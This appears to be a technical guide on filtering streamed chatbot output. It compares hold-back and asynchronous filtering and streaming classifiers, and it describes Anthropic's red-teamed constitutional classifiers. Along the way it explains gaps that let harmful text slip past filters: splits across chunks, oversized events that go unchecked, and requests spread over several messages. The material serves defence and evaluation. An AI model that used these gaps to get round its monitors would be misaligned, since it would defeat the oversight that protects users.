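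The most practical argument for asynchronous filtering is that developers may disable a filter that makes their product feel broken. When 中秋 陆 (2023), in *problem with streaming chat api*, complained that Azure's stream arrived in lumps, another user traced the problem to the content filter and suggested applying to have it disabled. Asynchronous filtering gives such users a better option, since an exposure window of 1,000 characters is certainly better than no filter. A developer in the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk* switched to it and reported that the model began to respond "in lightning speed".

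But these developers were fixing a speed problem, and the fix changed what their users could see. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular web development toolkit, lists the asynchronous filter as one solution users report. Someone who follows that advice on a shared deployment lengthens the time that users of every application on it may see harmful text before the filter flags it. The shop should treat a change of release mode as a change to its safety settings and have the same people approve it.

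### Holding only the opening

DefenseClaw, a gateway from Cisco, combines the two methods. In its blocking mode, it holds the first 1,024 bytes of an answer, scans them and releases them if they pass. It then streams the rest, scanning again each time the answer has grown by at least 500 characters. If a scan finds a violation, the gateway sends a block message in the provider's format and ends the stream. It holds tool-call arguments until the stream has finished and they have passed inspection.

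This suits answers that go wrong at the start, for example when the model agrees to a request it should have refused. The gateway also scans a short reply in full before releasing any of it. But the opening delay is long. At 200 characters a second, 1,024 bytes of English take about five seconds, nearly four times the wait for a 200-character chunk.

Scans during the stream use only fixed patterns. DefenseClaw can also use a language model to judge the text, but Cisco considers this too slow to do repeatedly, so it happens only before the model call and after the answer is complete. The design therefore has two exposure windows. Patterns run almost instantly, so about 500 characters can follow a forbidden phrase before a scan detects it. Only the language model judge might detect bad advice about a heater, and by then the customer has the entire answer.

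The shop could narrow this gap by holding a shorter opening and running its 0.3-second classifier on both the opening and the later text. If it checked 200 characters at a time, the first text would appear after 1.3 seconds and a later violation could run for at most 260 characters. The first text would appear no sooner than with chunked hold-back, but the rest would flow continuously instead of arriving in small, regular steps. That seems a poor trade unless those steps really bother customers. Holding only the opening makes more sense when checks are slow or irregular, because the text keeps flowing while the filter catches up.

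DefenseClaw's observe mode forwards every chunk during a stream without blocking and relies on a log entry at the end, so the shop should not count it as coverage.

### Chunk size and the cost of checking

Smaller chunks shorten the delay and the exposure window but require more checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets the default interval for Bedrock agents at 50 characters. At that interval, a 5,000-character answer needs 100 checks, compared with 25 at the shop's interval of 200 characters.

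AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a company that gives an AI coding assistant to 15 developers after a successful pilot with two. Each developer's assistant writes functions of about 5,000 characters, and each function triggers 100 checks. When all 15 developers start work together, Bedrock rejects requests for exceeding the rate limit, and code completions stall mid-stream.

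At 200 characters a second, each function takes 25 seconds to generate, so the 15 developers together produce 60 checks a second, a heavy load for such a small team. AWS puts the load at 1,500 checks a second, which would be true only if every function took one second to generate.

The way AWS measures usage makes short intervals worse. It counts in text units of 1,000 characters, rounds up, and counts each type of safeguard separately. The company in the example has three safeguards, so a check of 50 characters uses three text units, as much as a check of 1,000 characters would. The effect on a 5,000-character answer is large:

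| Interval | Checks | Text units, three safeguards | First text under hold-back | Exposure if asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 100 | 300 | 0.55 seconds | 110 characters |
| 200 characters | 25 | 75 | 1.3 seconds | 260 characters |
| 1,000 characters | 5 | 15 | 5.3 seconds | 1,060 characters |

The first row assumes that checks can run in parallel, and all three assume that a check takes 0.3 seconds whatever its length.

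AWS recommends an interval of 1,000 characters, which cuts the number of checks by a factor of 20. It also makes the exposure window almost ten times as large, or makes the first chunk take almost ten times as long to arrive. For the shop's chat, 200 characters looks like a sensible middle value.

For code, AWS would go further and check mainly at fixed points, such as when the answer is complete or when the assistant saves a file. It compares this to the scripts programmers run before committing changes to a shared repository. The comparison is fair for code that does nothing until someone saves and runs it, but not for a chat window, where text can do harm as soon as a customer reads it. AWS calls intermediate output "ephemeral", but the service has already released that output if a person is watching the stream.

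These settings are easy to misjudge because products use different units. AWS counts characters, DefenseClaw counts bytes for its opening buffer, and NeMo counts tokens. The gateway company Kong, whose plug-in sends streamed text to Bedrock's filter, also counts tokens. The example in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* uses a buffer of 50 tokens, or about 200 characters of English, which is four times the AWS default of 50 characters. The shop should convert every interval to characters before comparing routes, and then count the checks in its log. The count can also reveal a misspelled setting. AWS's sample code uses the name `guardrailStreamingInterval`, but its reference for agents uses `applyGuardrailInterval`, and a service may ignore a name it does not recognize.

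### What stopping a stream can enforce

Some rules are beyond any filter that can only stop a stream, however fast and accurate it is. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper from 2000, considered monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. In formal terms, let P be the set of permitted runs. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a number of steps i such that

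for every continuation τ, the first i steps of σ followed by τ are also outside P.

The violation, in other words, happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it.

In a streamed answer, each step releases one character. "Never show a full card number" is a safety property because once the last digit is released, no later text can undo the violation. A monitor that checks each character before it is released can withhold that last digit.

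The rule "Advice to leave a heater on must come with a fire warning" is not a safety property, because an answer that lacks the warning can still supply it later. After "Yes, you can leave it on overnight", the next sentence may contain the warning. If the monitor stops the stream there, it may lose a good answer. If it lets the stream continue, the model may finish without the warning, or the connection may break first. Schneider points out that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule in place of one it cannot enforce, at the risk of forbidding acceptable runs. Here the shop could require the warning to come before the advice. That rule is a safety property, because releasing the advice with no warning above it breaks the rule, whatever text follows.

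Buffering allows the shop to keep the original rule. Basin, Jugé and colleagues recount in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* that Ligatti and others studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. A hold-back buffer likewise suppresses the text as the model writes it and inserts it after the verdict. The filter can hold "Yes, you can leave it on overnight" until the warning appears and then release both, or replace them with a refusal.

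The buffer has to hold enough text to check the rule, though. If one 200-character chunk ends with the advice and the next starts with the warning, the filter must either release the advice without its warning or block an acceptable answer. To enforce a rule about what an answer must contain somewhere, the shop has to hold the whole answer. Even then, the filter cannot detect whether the assistant gives two customers different advice about the same heater, because it checks each answer separately.

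Asynchronous filtering is weaker than both kinds of monitor because it does not stop the violating step. Basin and colleagues extended Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. If an action it can only observe breaks a rule, the monitor can detect the violation but not prevent it. An asynchronous filter can only observe text that has already been sent, so it cannot enforce the rule that customers never see a violation.

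The shop can enforce a limit on what follows a violation. Basin and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids logins for a certain time after a system failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure, but it can refuse the logins. Similarly, the shop can enforce the rule that no more than 260 characters follow a violation, because it still controls the later characters.

The formula for E does not guarantee this by itself, because d can rise when the classifier is busy. If a check takes two seconds instead of 0.3, the exposure window grows from 260 characters to at least 600. To make 260 a firm limit, the server must count the characters it has released without a verdict and pause the stream when the count reaches 260. Customers would notice a pause only when the classifier is slow.

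The limit has to be on how much text is released without a verdict, not on the classifier's response time. Schneider argues that, when programs share a resource, a monitor can enforce a maximum wait measured in execution steps but not in seconds, because it cannot stop the clock. Similarly, the shop can always stop sending text, but it cannot ensure that every verdict arrives within 0.3 seconds. Setting the limit to zero gives hold-back, in which the server releases nothing without a verdict. The shop can therefore run both modes with the same code and choose a limit for each route.

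## Choose a detector that can judge unfinished text

The exposure figures for streamed text apply to an ideal filter, which flags a violation as soon as it reads one and flags nothing else. Most classifiers, however, were trained to judge finished answers and are much less reliable on a prefix, the beginning of an answer that the model is still writing.

Suppose the shop's assistant writes: "Many people dry a wet coat by hanging it over the heater overnight. Please don't, because this starts house fires." The full answer is good advice, but after the first sentence the filter has only a description of a dangerous habit. A classifier trained on finished answers treats that sentence as the whole answer. A harmless opening can also lead to bad advice, which no filter can detect before it is written.

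### What goes wrong on prefixes

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, to classify finished answers. They then ran it on each answer as it grew, token by token. It passed 93.3% of harmless answers when they were finished, but only 63.2% when it checked them as they grew. Such a filter would interrupt about 22,000 of the shop's 60,000 streamed answers a day. Checking answers as they grew did catch more of the harmful ones, 98.4% instead of 92.3%.

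Both changes occur because the last prefix is the whole answer. If a single flag stops the stream, a filter that checks every prefix stops everything it would have stopped at the end, plus whatever it flags along the way. Li and colleagues had already reduced this effect by allowing the rule to require up to ten flags and choosing the number that worked best on separate data. ModernBERT, a much smaller model, had a smaller drop in the share of harmless answers it passed, from 96.9% to 90.7%.

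Classifiers in common use have the same weakness. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several of them after every sentence of the answers in StreamSafe, a dataset they built. The whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard, a family of filter models from Alibaba's Qwen team, stopped 45% of the safe answers, and Llama Guard 3 stopped 59%, although both did well when judging the same answers in full. StreamSafe includes the model's reasoning, which may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it, so an assistant that shows only its replies would probably have fewer safe answers stopped.

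Training only on complete answers also makes a filter slower to flag harmful ones. When Yu and colleagues trained their own filter this way, its first alarm on harmful answers from WildGuardTest, a public test set, came at sentence 8.9 on average. When they added prefixes of answers to the training data, the average fell to sentence 2.6. The filter trained with prefixes stopped 4.5% of the harmless answers in that set, so it was not flagging everything.

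### Accuracy, timing and false stops

Papers on streaming filters usually lead with response-level F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer counts as flagged if the filter would have stopped it at any point. Some papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. Neither F1 nor macro F1 measures how early the filter flags an answer, so a filter that catches a violation at the last word scores the same as one that catches it immediately.

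Yu and colleagues report the share of harmful answers that a filter flags within the first k sentences. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) counts a stop as on time if it comes before the end of the sentence in which human annotators placed the start of the violation. Both measures count a flag as a success even if it comes before anything has gone wrong. The useful figure for the shop is the distance from the violation to the flag, because any extra text the filter needs to recognise a violation lengthens the exposure window under asynchronous filtering by the same amount. A filter that needs two more sentences, or about 250 characters, would raise the shop's window from 260 characters to 510.

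The remaining measure is the share of harmless answers that the filter stops at any point. Timing figures mean little without it, because a filter that stops every answer at the first word is never late. A false-positive rate per check cannot replace it, because the filter checks a long answer many times and any of those checks could wrongly stop it.

### Labels for every token

One remedy is to train the classifier on labels for individual tokens. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers, for this purpose. A language model labelled each sentence of each answer. In harmful sentences, the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the function words as harmless. In "Hang the coat over the heater", for example, the harmful words are "hang", "coat" and "heater".

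This is crude, since none of those words is dangerous, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss nuances. They had tried locating the harmful words by comparing a safety-trained model with an uncensored one and by asking a strong model, but found neither method reliable.

Their filter, the Streaming Content Monitor, comes in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. During training it has two outputs, one scoring each token and one scoring the whole answer. An extra penalty keeps them consistent:

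L = −log(1 − h + h · t)

where h is the harm score for the whole answer and t is the highest score of any token in it. If h is 0.9 and t is only 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If t is also 0.9, it falls to 0.09. The penalty works in one direction only: when h is near zero, it stays near zero whatever the tokens score. It therefore mainly prevents misses. Removing it from the 7-billion-parameter model reduced recall on harmful answers from 97.2% to 92.4%, while slightly more harmless answers passed.

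After training, the filter runs without its whole-answer output and stops the stream once it has flagged k tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version reached a macro F1 of 97.5, compared with 78.6 for the whole-answer classifier on prefixes. It stopped 2.3% of harmless answers, compared with 37% for that classifier. On average, it caught harmful answers within the first 18% of their tokens. These results come only from FineHarm's own test portion, which has the same sources and the same crude labels as the training data.

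The count of flagged tokens never resets, so the filter is more likely to stop a long harmless answer by mistake. If it wrongly flags one token in 200, a harmless answer of 1,250 tokens gets about six flags, enough to stop it at k = 5.

### Finding where the violation begins

Qwen3Guard has a streaming version, which labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. An operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that cover 119 languages and dialects.

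To create the training labels, the Qwen team looked for the first token at which an answer becomes unsafe. For each prefix of a harmful answer, several language models wrote possible continuations, and the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard rated them. If it rated at least 85% unsafe or controversial, a much larger model then judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what came next. Every token before the first one that failed both tests was labeled safe, and that token and all later ones took the label of the whole answer.

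The second test matters because a model that has started a harmful answer will often continue it, even if the words so far are harmless. Without that test, harmless openings would have been labeled as violations.

In use, the filter stops an answer only after flagging two tokens in a row. This adds a delay of about four characters but removes momentary errors. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming model averaged an F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the whole-answer version. Both averages use whichever of the strict and loose modes did better on each test set, so an operator who has to choose one mode should expect slightly lower scores.

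For 86% of the 813 harmful answers in a timing test, the filter's first flag was in the sentence that human annotators had marked. Examples that included reasoning text were harder, and the filter caught about 67% of those 569 examples within the first 128 tokens.

The streaming model also saves computation because it processes each token once. A whole-answer classifier that checks every 32 tokens has to start from the beginning at each check, unless it can reuse its earlier computation. Without that reuse, checking the shop's 5,000-character comparison of heaters, which is about 1,250 tokens, means processing about 26,000 tokens, 21 times as many as the streaming model.

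### Deciding at the end of each sentence

Yu and colleagues argue that a single token is too little text to judge and that waiting for the whole answer is too late. Their filter, SentGuard, judges the text at the end of each sentence, using the customer's question and everything the model has written so far.

The researchers trained the detector on StreamSafe, which contains 62,000 full and partial conversations and covers eight kinds of harm. Some come from simulated harmful questions, each with safe and unsafe answers, and others from an existing public dataset. The researchers cut the answers at sentence boundaries to make prefixes, taking more from around the first unsafe sentence, where the detector most needs training examples. Each prefix is labelled safe, uncertain or unsafe. They trained the main model, which has four billion parameters, on complete answers first, then on a mixture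 of complete answers and prefixes. Versions with 3 to 30 billion parameters performed almost equally well on StreamSafe, so a larger model may not be worth its cost.

SentGuard holds back each sentence to check it while the model writes the next one. A check takes 36 milliseconds, less than most models need to write a sentence, so the added delay is usually only the check itself. At the shop's speeds, a 125-character sentence takes 0.6 seconds to write and 0.3 seconds to check. The first sentence would appear after about 0.9 seconds, slightly sooner than a 200-character chunk.

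Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, but it also stopped 7.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, a shop would interrupt more than 4,400 harmless answers a day, although ordinary questions about heaters should cause fewer false alarms than safety benchmarks do.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

StreamGuard, the filter that Kavumba and colleagues propose, estimates how harmful the answer is likely to become. To produce a training target for a prefix, they had four language models write four continuations each. A judge then gave each completed answer a score between 0 and 1, and the target is the average:

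V = (1/16) · (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆)

If 12 of a prefix's 16 continuations are fully harmful and the other four are harmless, the prefix gets a target of 0.75, even if it contains nothing objectionable yet. Most continuations of "You can dry your coat" are harmless, so it scores low. "You can dry your coat by hanging it directly over the" would score much higher. Qwen3Guard's labels would mark both fragments as safe.

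StreamGuard's main models have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. StreamGuard stops only after two flagged tokens in a row. Because its training targets are attached to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens, the team could reuse them to train models from other families. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google trained on these targets reached an F1 of 81.3, close to the 81.9 of the largest StreamGuard model.

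The method used to combine the 16 scores affects how cautious the filter is. Using the highest score instead of the average raised the share of violations caught on time from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised false stops on a set of deliberately tricky harmless answers from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the lowest score reduced false stops only to 4.1%, but it cut on-time catches to 82.5%.

### A deployed design from Anthropic

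*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filters, which are meant to block prompts worded to bypass the model's safety training and obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The output classifier is a language model with an extra output that estimates, at each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The stream stops if the estimate passes a threshold. Another model generated the training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

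Outside testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours trying to get past a prototype classifier system. None found one approach that answered all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but the prototype also refused far too many ordinary requests. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It did not go through the same human trial, so that trial's result applies only to the prototype.

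The human trial also found a fault that no classifier could have prevented. In one report that seemed to show a way past the system, the classifier had flagged the answer correctly, but an error in the surrounding software released up to 128 more tokens after the flag. At the shop, that would be about 500 characters. A detector's score is therefore useful only if someone has also tested that output stops after a flag.

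*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. In one change, the filter reads the answer together with the question. The shop's filter would also need the question to judge replies such as "Yes, on the lowest setting".

The other main change was to check in two stages. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers the model already computed while writing, scores every token with almost no extra computation. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic goes to the second stage. The system uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation.

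The team ran this system beside real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. They compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 version, but their own table lists 0.073% for the earlier design, which makes the improvement look much smaller. The same table gives 0.038% for a single classifier that reads question and answer together, so the real gain is lower running costs. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a way to get comparably detailed answers to all eight questions, and only one attack qualified as high-risk. These results don't prove that the system is secure, because specialists outside the test program had beaten an intermediate version that also passed its trial.

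The shop can't copy this design if it rents its model, because the provider doesn't expose the internal numbers that the probe needs. It also shouldn't expect a rate as low as 0.05%, because its customers ask about heaters and fire all day, while few ordinary conversations come near weapons.

### Token, sentence or forecast?

| Filter | Decides | What it learns about unfinished text | When it stops |
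|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | At each token | Which words belong to harmful sentences | After k flagged tokens |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | At each token | Whether the text is already unsafe | After two flags in a row |
| SentGuard | At each sentence | Whether the text so far is safe, uncertain or unsafe | After one flag |
| StreamGuard | At each token | How harmful the likely continuations are | After two flags in a row |
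| Anthropic, 2025 | At each token | Whether the finished answer is harmful | When the score passes a threshold |
| Anthropic, 2026 | At each token, with a second stage if needed | Whether the finished answer is harmful, with most weight on the most suspicious tokens | When the combined score passes a threshold |

Yu and colleagues' results only weakly support their claim that deciding at each token causes unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. On the four public test sets, Qwen3Guard's streaming model stopped 8.5% of harmless answers on average and SentGuard stopped 8.1%, and the Qwen model did better on two of the four. There is stronger evidence that SentGuard detects harm sooner. Within two sentences, it caught 91% of the harmful answers in those sets, while the Qwen model caught 78%. The gap was wider on StreamSafe, at 90% against 37%, but SentGuard had been trained on the same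 kind of data.

Kavumba and colleagues compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard on the Qwen team's 813 harmful answers. At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. But the test includes no harmless answers, so a filter that stopped every answer at the second token would get a perfect score. In 91% of the answers, the violation also starts in the first sentence, so there is very little to forecast.

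StreamGuard stopped 4.5% of the answers in the separate set of tricky harmless answers, and Qwen3Guard stopped 4.6%, so StreamGuard does not seem to have gained its advantage by stopping more harmless answers. It led by 1.5 points in overall F1, but by less than one point over Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter model. Both filters learned from the judgements of Qwen3Guard's whole-answer model, so they may share its blind spots.

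Anthropic trained its 2025 classifier to give every prefix the label of the finished answer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, the training data labels the same words both ways and pushes the score for the opening towards 50%. Their new training method gives little weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless, so the probe can rate the opening as safe and react only when the harm appears. In a test with refusal rates held equal, this method and score smoothing each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

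Kavumba and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2025 design, and their averaged targets also give a shared opening a low score. The remaining disagreement is about text that is still harmless but nearly always leads to harm. Stopping there makes sense when the service releases text immediately and cannot take it back. If the shop holds text back, it can wait for the actual violation, which a reviewer can then recognise in the log. A stop based on a forecast may leave the reviewer with only harmless text, such as half a sentence about drying coats.

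The published scores don't show which filter is best. On a test set called SafeRLHF, the Qwen team reports an F1 of 70.5 for its 8-billion-parameter whole-answer model and 45.2 for Llama Guard 3. Yu and colleagues report 93.2 and 88.7 for the same two models on a test set of the same name, so the two teams must have used different items or labels. Li and colleagues used only their own data, and none of these teams ran all four of the openly described filters on the same answers.

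A sentence-level filter seems the natural first candidate for a shop that holds back customer chat until it has been checked, because sentences are sensible units to release and give the filter more context. A service that filters asynchronously has more to gain from token-level decisions, which shorten the time users are exposed to harmful text. Either business should test at least two filters on its own answers, with some harmful ones added, before choosing one.

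### How false stops accumulate

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless prefixes it checks. The shop's 5,000-character comparison has about 40 sentences, so a sentence-level filter makes 40 decisions. If p is the error rate per decision, n the number of decisions, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless answers that it stops is

F = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

An error rate that sounds negligible therefore ruins about one long answer in 26. Checking more often makes it worse, and requiring two flags in a row helps enormously, as long as the errors really are independent:

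| Filter checks | Decisions | Stopped by one flag | Stopped by two flags in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | 0.1% | Not possible |
| Every 200 characters | 25 | 2.5% | 0.002% |
| Every sentence | 40 | 3.9% | 0.004% |
| Every token | 1,250 | 71% | 0.12% |

In practice, false alarms at successive checks aren't independent. Each prefix contains all the text of the one before it, so whatever confused the filter at sentence 10 is still there at sentence 11. Some subjects also cause far more false alarms than others. Whatever the correlation, F lies between p and n · p, here between 0.1% and 4%. The figure that assumes independence is close to the top of that range, so real filters with the same error rate will usually stop fewer answers.

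But the stops may affect the same group of customers. Suppose all the false alarms occur in the 1% of answers that discuss fire safety, where the filter wrongly flags one sentence in ten. The average error rate is still 0.1% per decision. The filter now stops only about 1% of harmless answers, but these include more than 98% of the long answers about fire safety, which are probably the ones the shop least wants to lose.

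Correlated errors also make it less useful to require a second flag before stopping an answer. If a wrong flag on one sentence gives the next sentence a 50% chance of being wrongly flagged, a single-flag rule stops about 2% of harmless answers and a two-flag rule about 1%. The second flag halves the false stops, whereas it would cut them a thousandfold if the errors were independent.

Waiting for a second flag means holding back or exposing more text: about four characters if the unit is a token, but 125 if it is a sentence. A violation in the last sentence can never get a second flag, so the rule needs to accept a single flag on the finished answer. Cunningham and colleagues instead smooth the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, using a 16-token average in training, so that one odd token cannot stop an answer by itself.

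Under every such rule, fewer false stops mean more misses. When Li and colleagues required ten flagged tokens for a stop instead of one, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, but recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Raising the score threshold has a similar effect.

The shop can avoid assumptions about independence by basing the threshold on each answer's highest score. It collects, say, 10,000 harmless answers from its own traffic, runs the filter on every prefix as it would in production, and records the highest score for each answer. To stop no more than 0.1% of them, it sets the threshold so that only ten answers exceed it. If the rule needs two flags in a row, the shop instead takes the lower score of each neighbouring pair and records the highest of those for each answer. It should then read the ten answers the filter would stop, in case they are all about fire safety, and measure how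 many known violations the filter still catches at that threshold.

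## Catch content that is split across chunks, messages and fields

Even a well-chosen detector misses a violation that is split across chunks, fields or messages if no single check covers all of it.

### Patterns of known length

Suppose the shop's assistant must never give out staff members' private phone numbers, which have 12 characters, as in 555-010-0142. A pattern can find any such number that arrives whole, but the service checks streamed text in chunks of 200 characters. A number that starts at character 195 has six characters in one chunk and six in the next, and neither half matches the pattern. This split happens whenever a number starts in the last 11 of a chunk's 200 positions, so even a perfect pattern would miss 5.5% of the phone numbers.

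Overlapping the checks solves this. Let each check read a window of W characters and share O of them with the window before it, so that a new window starts every W − O characters. Now take any span of up to O + 1 characters, and the last window that starts at or before the beginning of the span. At most W − O − 1 characters of that window come before the span, because otherwise the next window would already have started. The span therefore ends no later than character

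(W − O − 1) + (O + 1) = W

of the window, which contains it whole. A span of O + 2 characters that starts at the same point would stick out by one, and the next window would start one character too late to include its beginning. O + 1 is therefore the exact limit.

For a 12-character number, the shop needs an overlap of 11 characters, so each check rereads the last 11 characters of the previous chunk. This adds 264 characters, or about 5%, to the text checked for a 5,000-character answer.

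The filter now detects every number, but part of a number can still reach the screen before the filter detects it. The first chunk contained only "555-01", so it passed and the service released it. When the next check finds the whole number, the service can withhold only the rest. In the worst case, the customer already has 11 of the 12 characters and can find the last one in at most ten guesses. If the number is for a payment card, she can calculate the last digit from the others because it is a checksum.

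To prevent this, the service must also hold back the last L − 1 characters of the text it has checked, where L is the length of the pattern. Suppose n characters have arrived and passed the check. A number that is still incomplete ends at character n + 1 or later, so it starts at character n − L + 2 or later. The service has released at most the first n − L + 1 characters, so no part of the number has reached the customer.

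| Number starting at character 195 | Overlap only | Overlap and tail hold-back |
|---|---|---|
| Released after the first check | Characters 1 to 200 | Characters 1 to 189 |
| Read by the second check | Characters 190 to 400 | Characters 190 to 400 |
| Part of the number the customer receives | "555-01" | None |
| What the service can still mask | The last six characters | The whole number |

The held characters wait for the next check, about a second later. Few customers will notice, since they receive the first 189 characters after 1.3 seconds as before. The service has to release the held characters after the final check, or every answer will lose its last 11 characters.

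L must include every character the pattern checks. If the pattern matches a number only when a space or full stop follows it, L is 13.

The agentgateway documentation doesn't mention any overlap between the gateway's 1,024-byte portions. If they don't overlap, the gateway would miss about 1% of 12-character numbers in long answers because those numbers would be split across two portions. An operator can check for overlap by setting the filter to block a harmless phrase and placing that phrase across a boundary in a test answer.

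### Meaning has no fixed length

No value of L works for a rule against dangerous heater advice. "Yes, that's fine" may depend on a sentence 3,000 characters earlier. The filter can judge each chunk alone, reread some or all of the earlier text, or keep the results of its earlier computation, known as its state. For an answer of 2,000 tokens in 50-token chunks, the costs are:

| Each check reads | Tokens read in total | Missed because of the split |
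|---|---|---|
| The new chunk | 2,000 | Anything that depends on an earlier chunk |
| The new chunk and up to 200 tokens before it | 9,500 | Anything that depends on text further back |
| All the text so far | 41,000 | Nothing |
| The new chunk, using stored state | 2,000 | Nothing, if the state is intact |

Full rescanning is expensive because the first check reads 50 tokens, the second 100 and the fortieth 2,000:

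50 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 50 × 820 = 41,000

For N tokens in chunks of c, the total is N(N + c)/2c. That total roughly quadruples, to 162,000 tokens, if the answer is twice as long, and roughly doubles, to 81,000, if the chunks are half the size.

A classifier can keep state if it reads from left to right, as the token-level filter of Kavumba and colleagues does. Its result for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so earlier results stay valid when more text arrives. ModernBERT reads in both directions, so each new token changes its results for all the earlier ones and it has to process the whole text again.

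Keeping state takes computation and memory that the token count doesn't measure. The classifier still relates each new token to the stored ones, and the state takes up memory while the stream is open. If the stream moves to another server partway through, that server must process the earlier text once. Otherwise it will classify the rest of the answer as if it were the beginning.

The customer's question is part of the context too. Cunningham and colleagues compared an Anthropic classifier that reads each answer in its full conversation with an earlier system that didn't. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and two in 226,000 attempts on the newer one. That is less than half the rate, although two is a small count to base a comparison on. The newer classifier cost about 50% more to run because it used a larger model to check the answers. Rereading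 the conversation added little to the cost, since the team cached the computation for text the classifier had already read.

### Check the text the customer will read

Overlap and state only help if the filter receives the text as it appears on the screen. A streamed answer arrives as server-sent events, and each event usually wraps its piece of text in JSON. If the phone number is split across three events, the raw data has labels, quotation marks and brackets between the parts, so the pattern won't match however large the overlap is. The server has to extract the text from each event and join the pieces before filtering. If the application requests two alternative answers in one stream, their pieces arrive mixed together, so each answer needs its own buffer. The network can also split an event, or even a single accented letter, so the server should join the bytes before decoding them.

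The filter also has to handle escapes, the codes that formats use for certain characters. JSON may write the "é" in "café" as `\u00e9`, and HTML writes "&" as `&amp;`. Markdown, a simple formatting notation, marks bold text with asterisks that disappear when the page is displayed. The filter should decode the text exactly as many times as the client does. Otherwise it checks different text from what the customer sees, either because some codes remain or because it has decoded too far. The surest way to match the client is to run the client's own rendering library on the server and check the plain text it produces.

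The filter should also join separate fields before checking them, in the order the page displays them and with the same line breaks. Suppose a structured answer has the title "Leaving a fan heater on overnight" and the advice "This is perfectly safe." Each is harmless alone, but together they are dangerous advice. A caption and its picture can combine in the same way. Joining fields that the page keeps apart causes false alarms, for example when a product code at the end of one field and a price at the start of another look like a phone number. If the mobile app arranges the fields differently from the website, the filter needs to check both versions.

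To mask a number found in the joined text, the server can record which event and field each character came from and mask the characters there, or it can discard the original events and send the masked text in a new one.

Every buffer has a size limit, and the engineer needs to know what happens to content that exceeds it. If a single event exceeds agentgateway's limit, 32 MiB by default, the gateway forwards it unchecked and resumes checking with the next event. No written answer comes near that size, but an operator who lowers the limit to save memory also lets smaller events bypass the filter. The shop's own server could drop oversized events instead.

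### Requests spread over a conversation

People can also divide a harmful request into several messages that each look harmless. Tail hold-back does not help here, because the customer already has the earlier answers. The service can only refuse the message that would complete the harmful request, so it needs a monitor that follows the conversation and recognises the pattern before that message is answered.

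Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested misuse monitors on 582 simulated conversations in which an AI agent carried out a harmful task in steps, and 583 harmless ones. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read the whole conversation caught 95.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 78.4% for a monitor that read only the agent's current message.

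However, the whole-conversation monitor timed its flags poorly. Its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in only 17% of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the badly timed flags in the study came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. When the researchers gave the monitor the same history but told it to judge only the agent's current action, the share of well-timed flags rose to 43%, and recall fell by little more than a point. An output filter already judges the assistant's side, so this improvement takes little extra work.

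Even among the monitors that judged actions, most flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A shop that blocks customers on such a flag would punish people its assistant had given nothing. One language model wrote all the conversations, and others marked where the harm began, so the figures may differ for real traffic.

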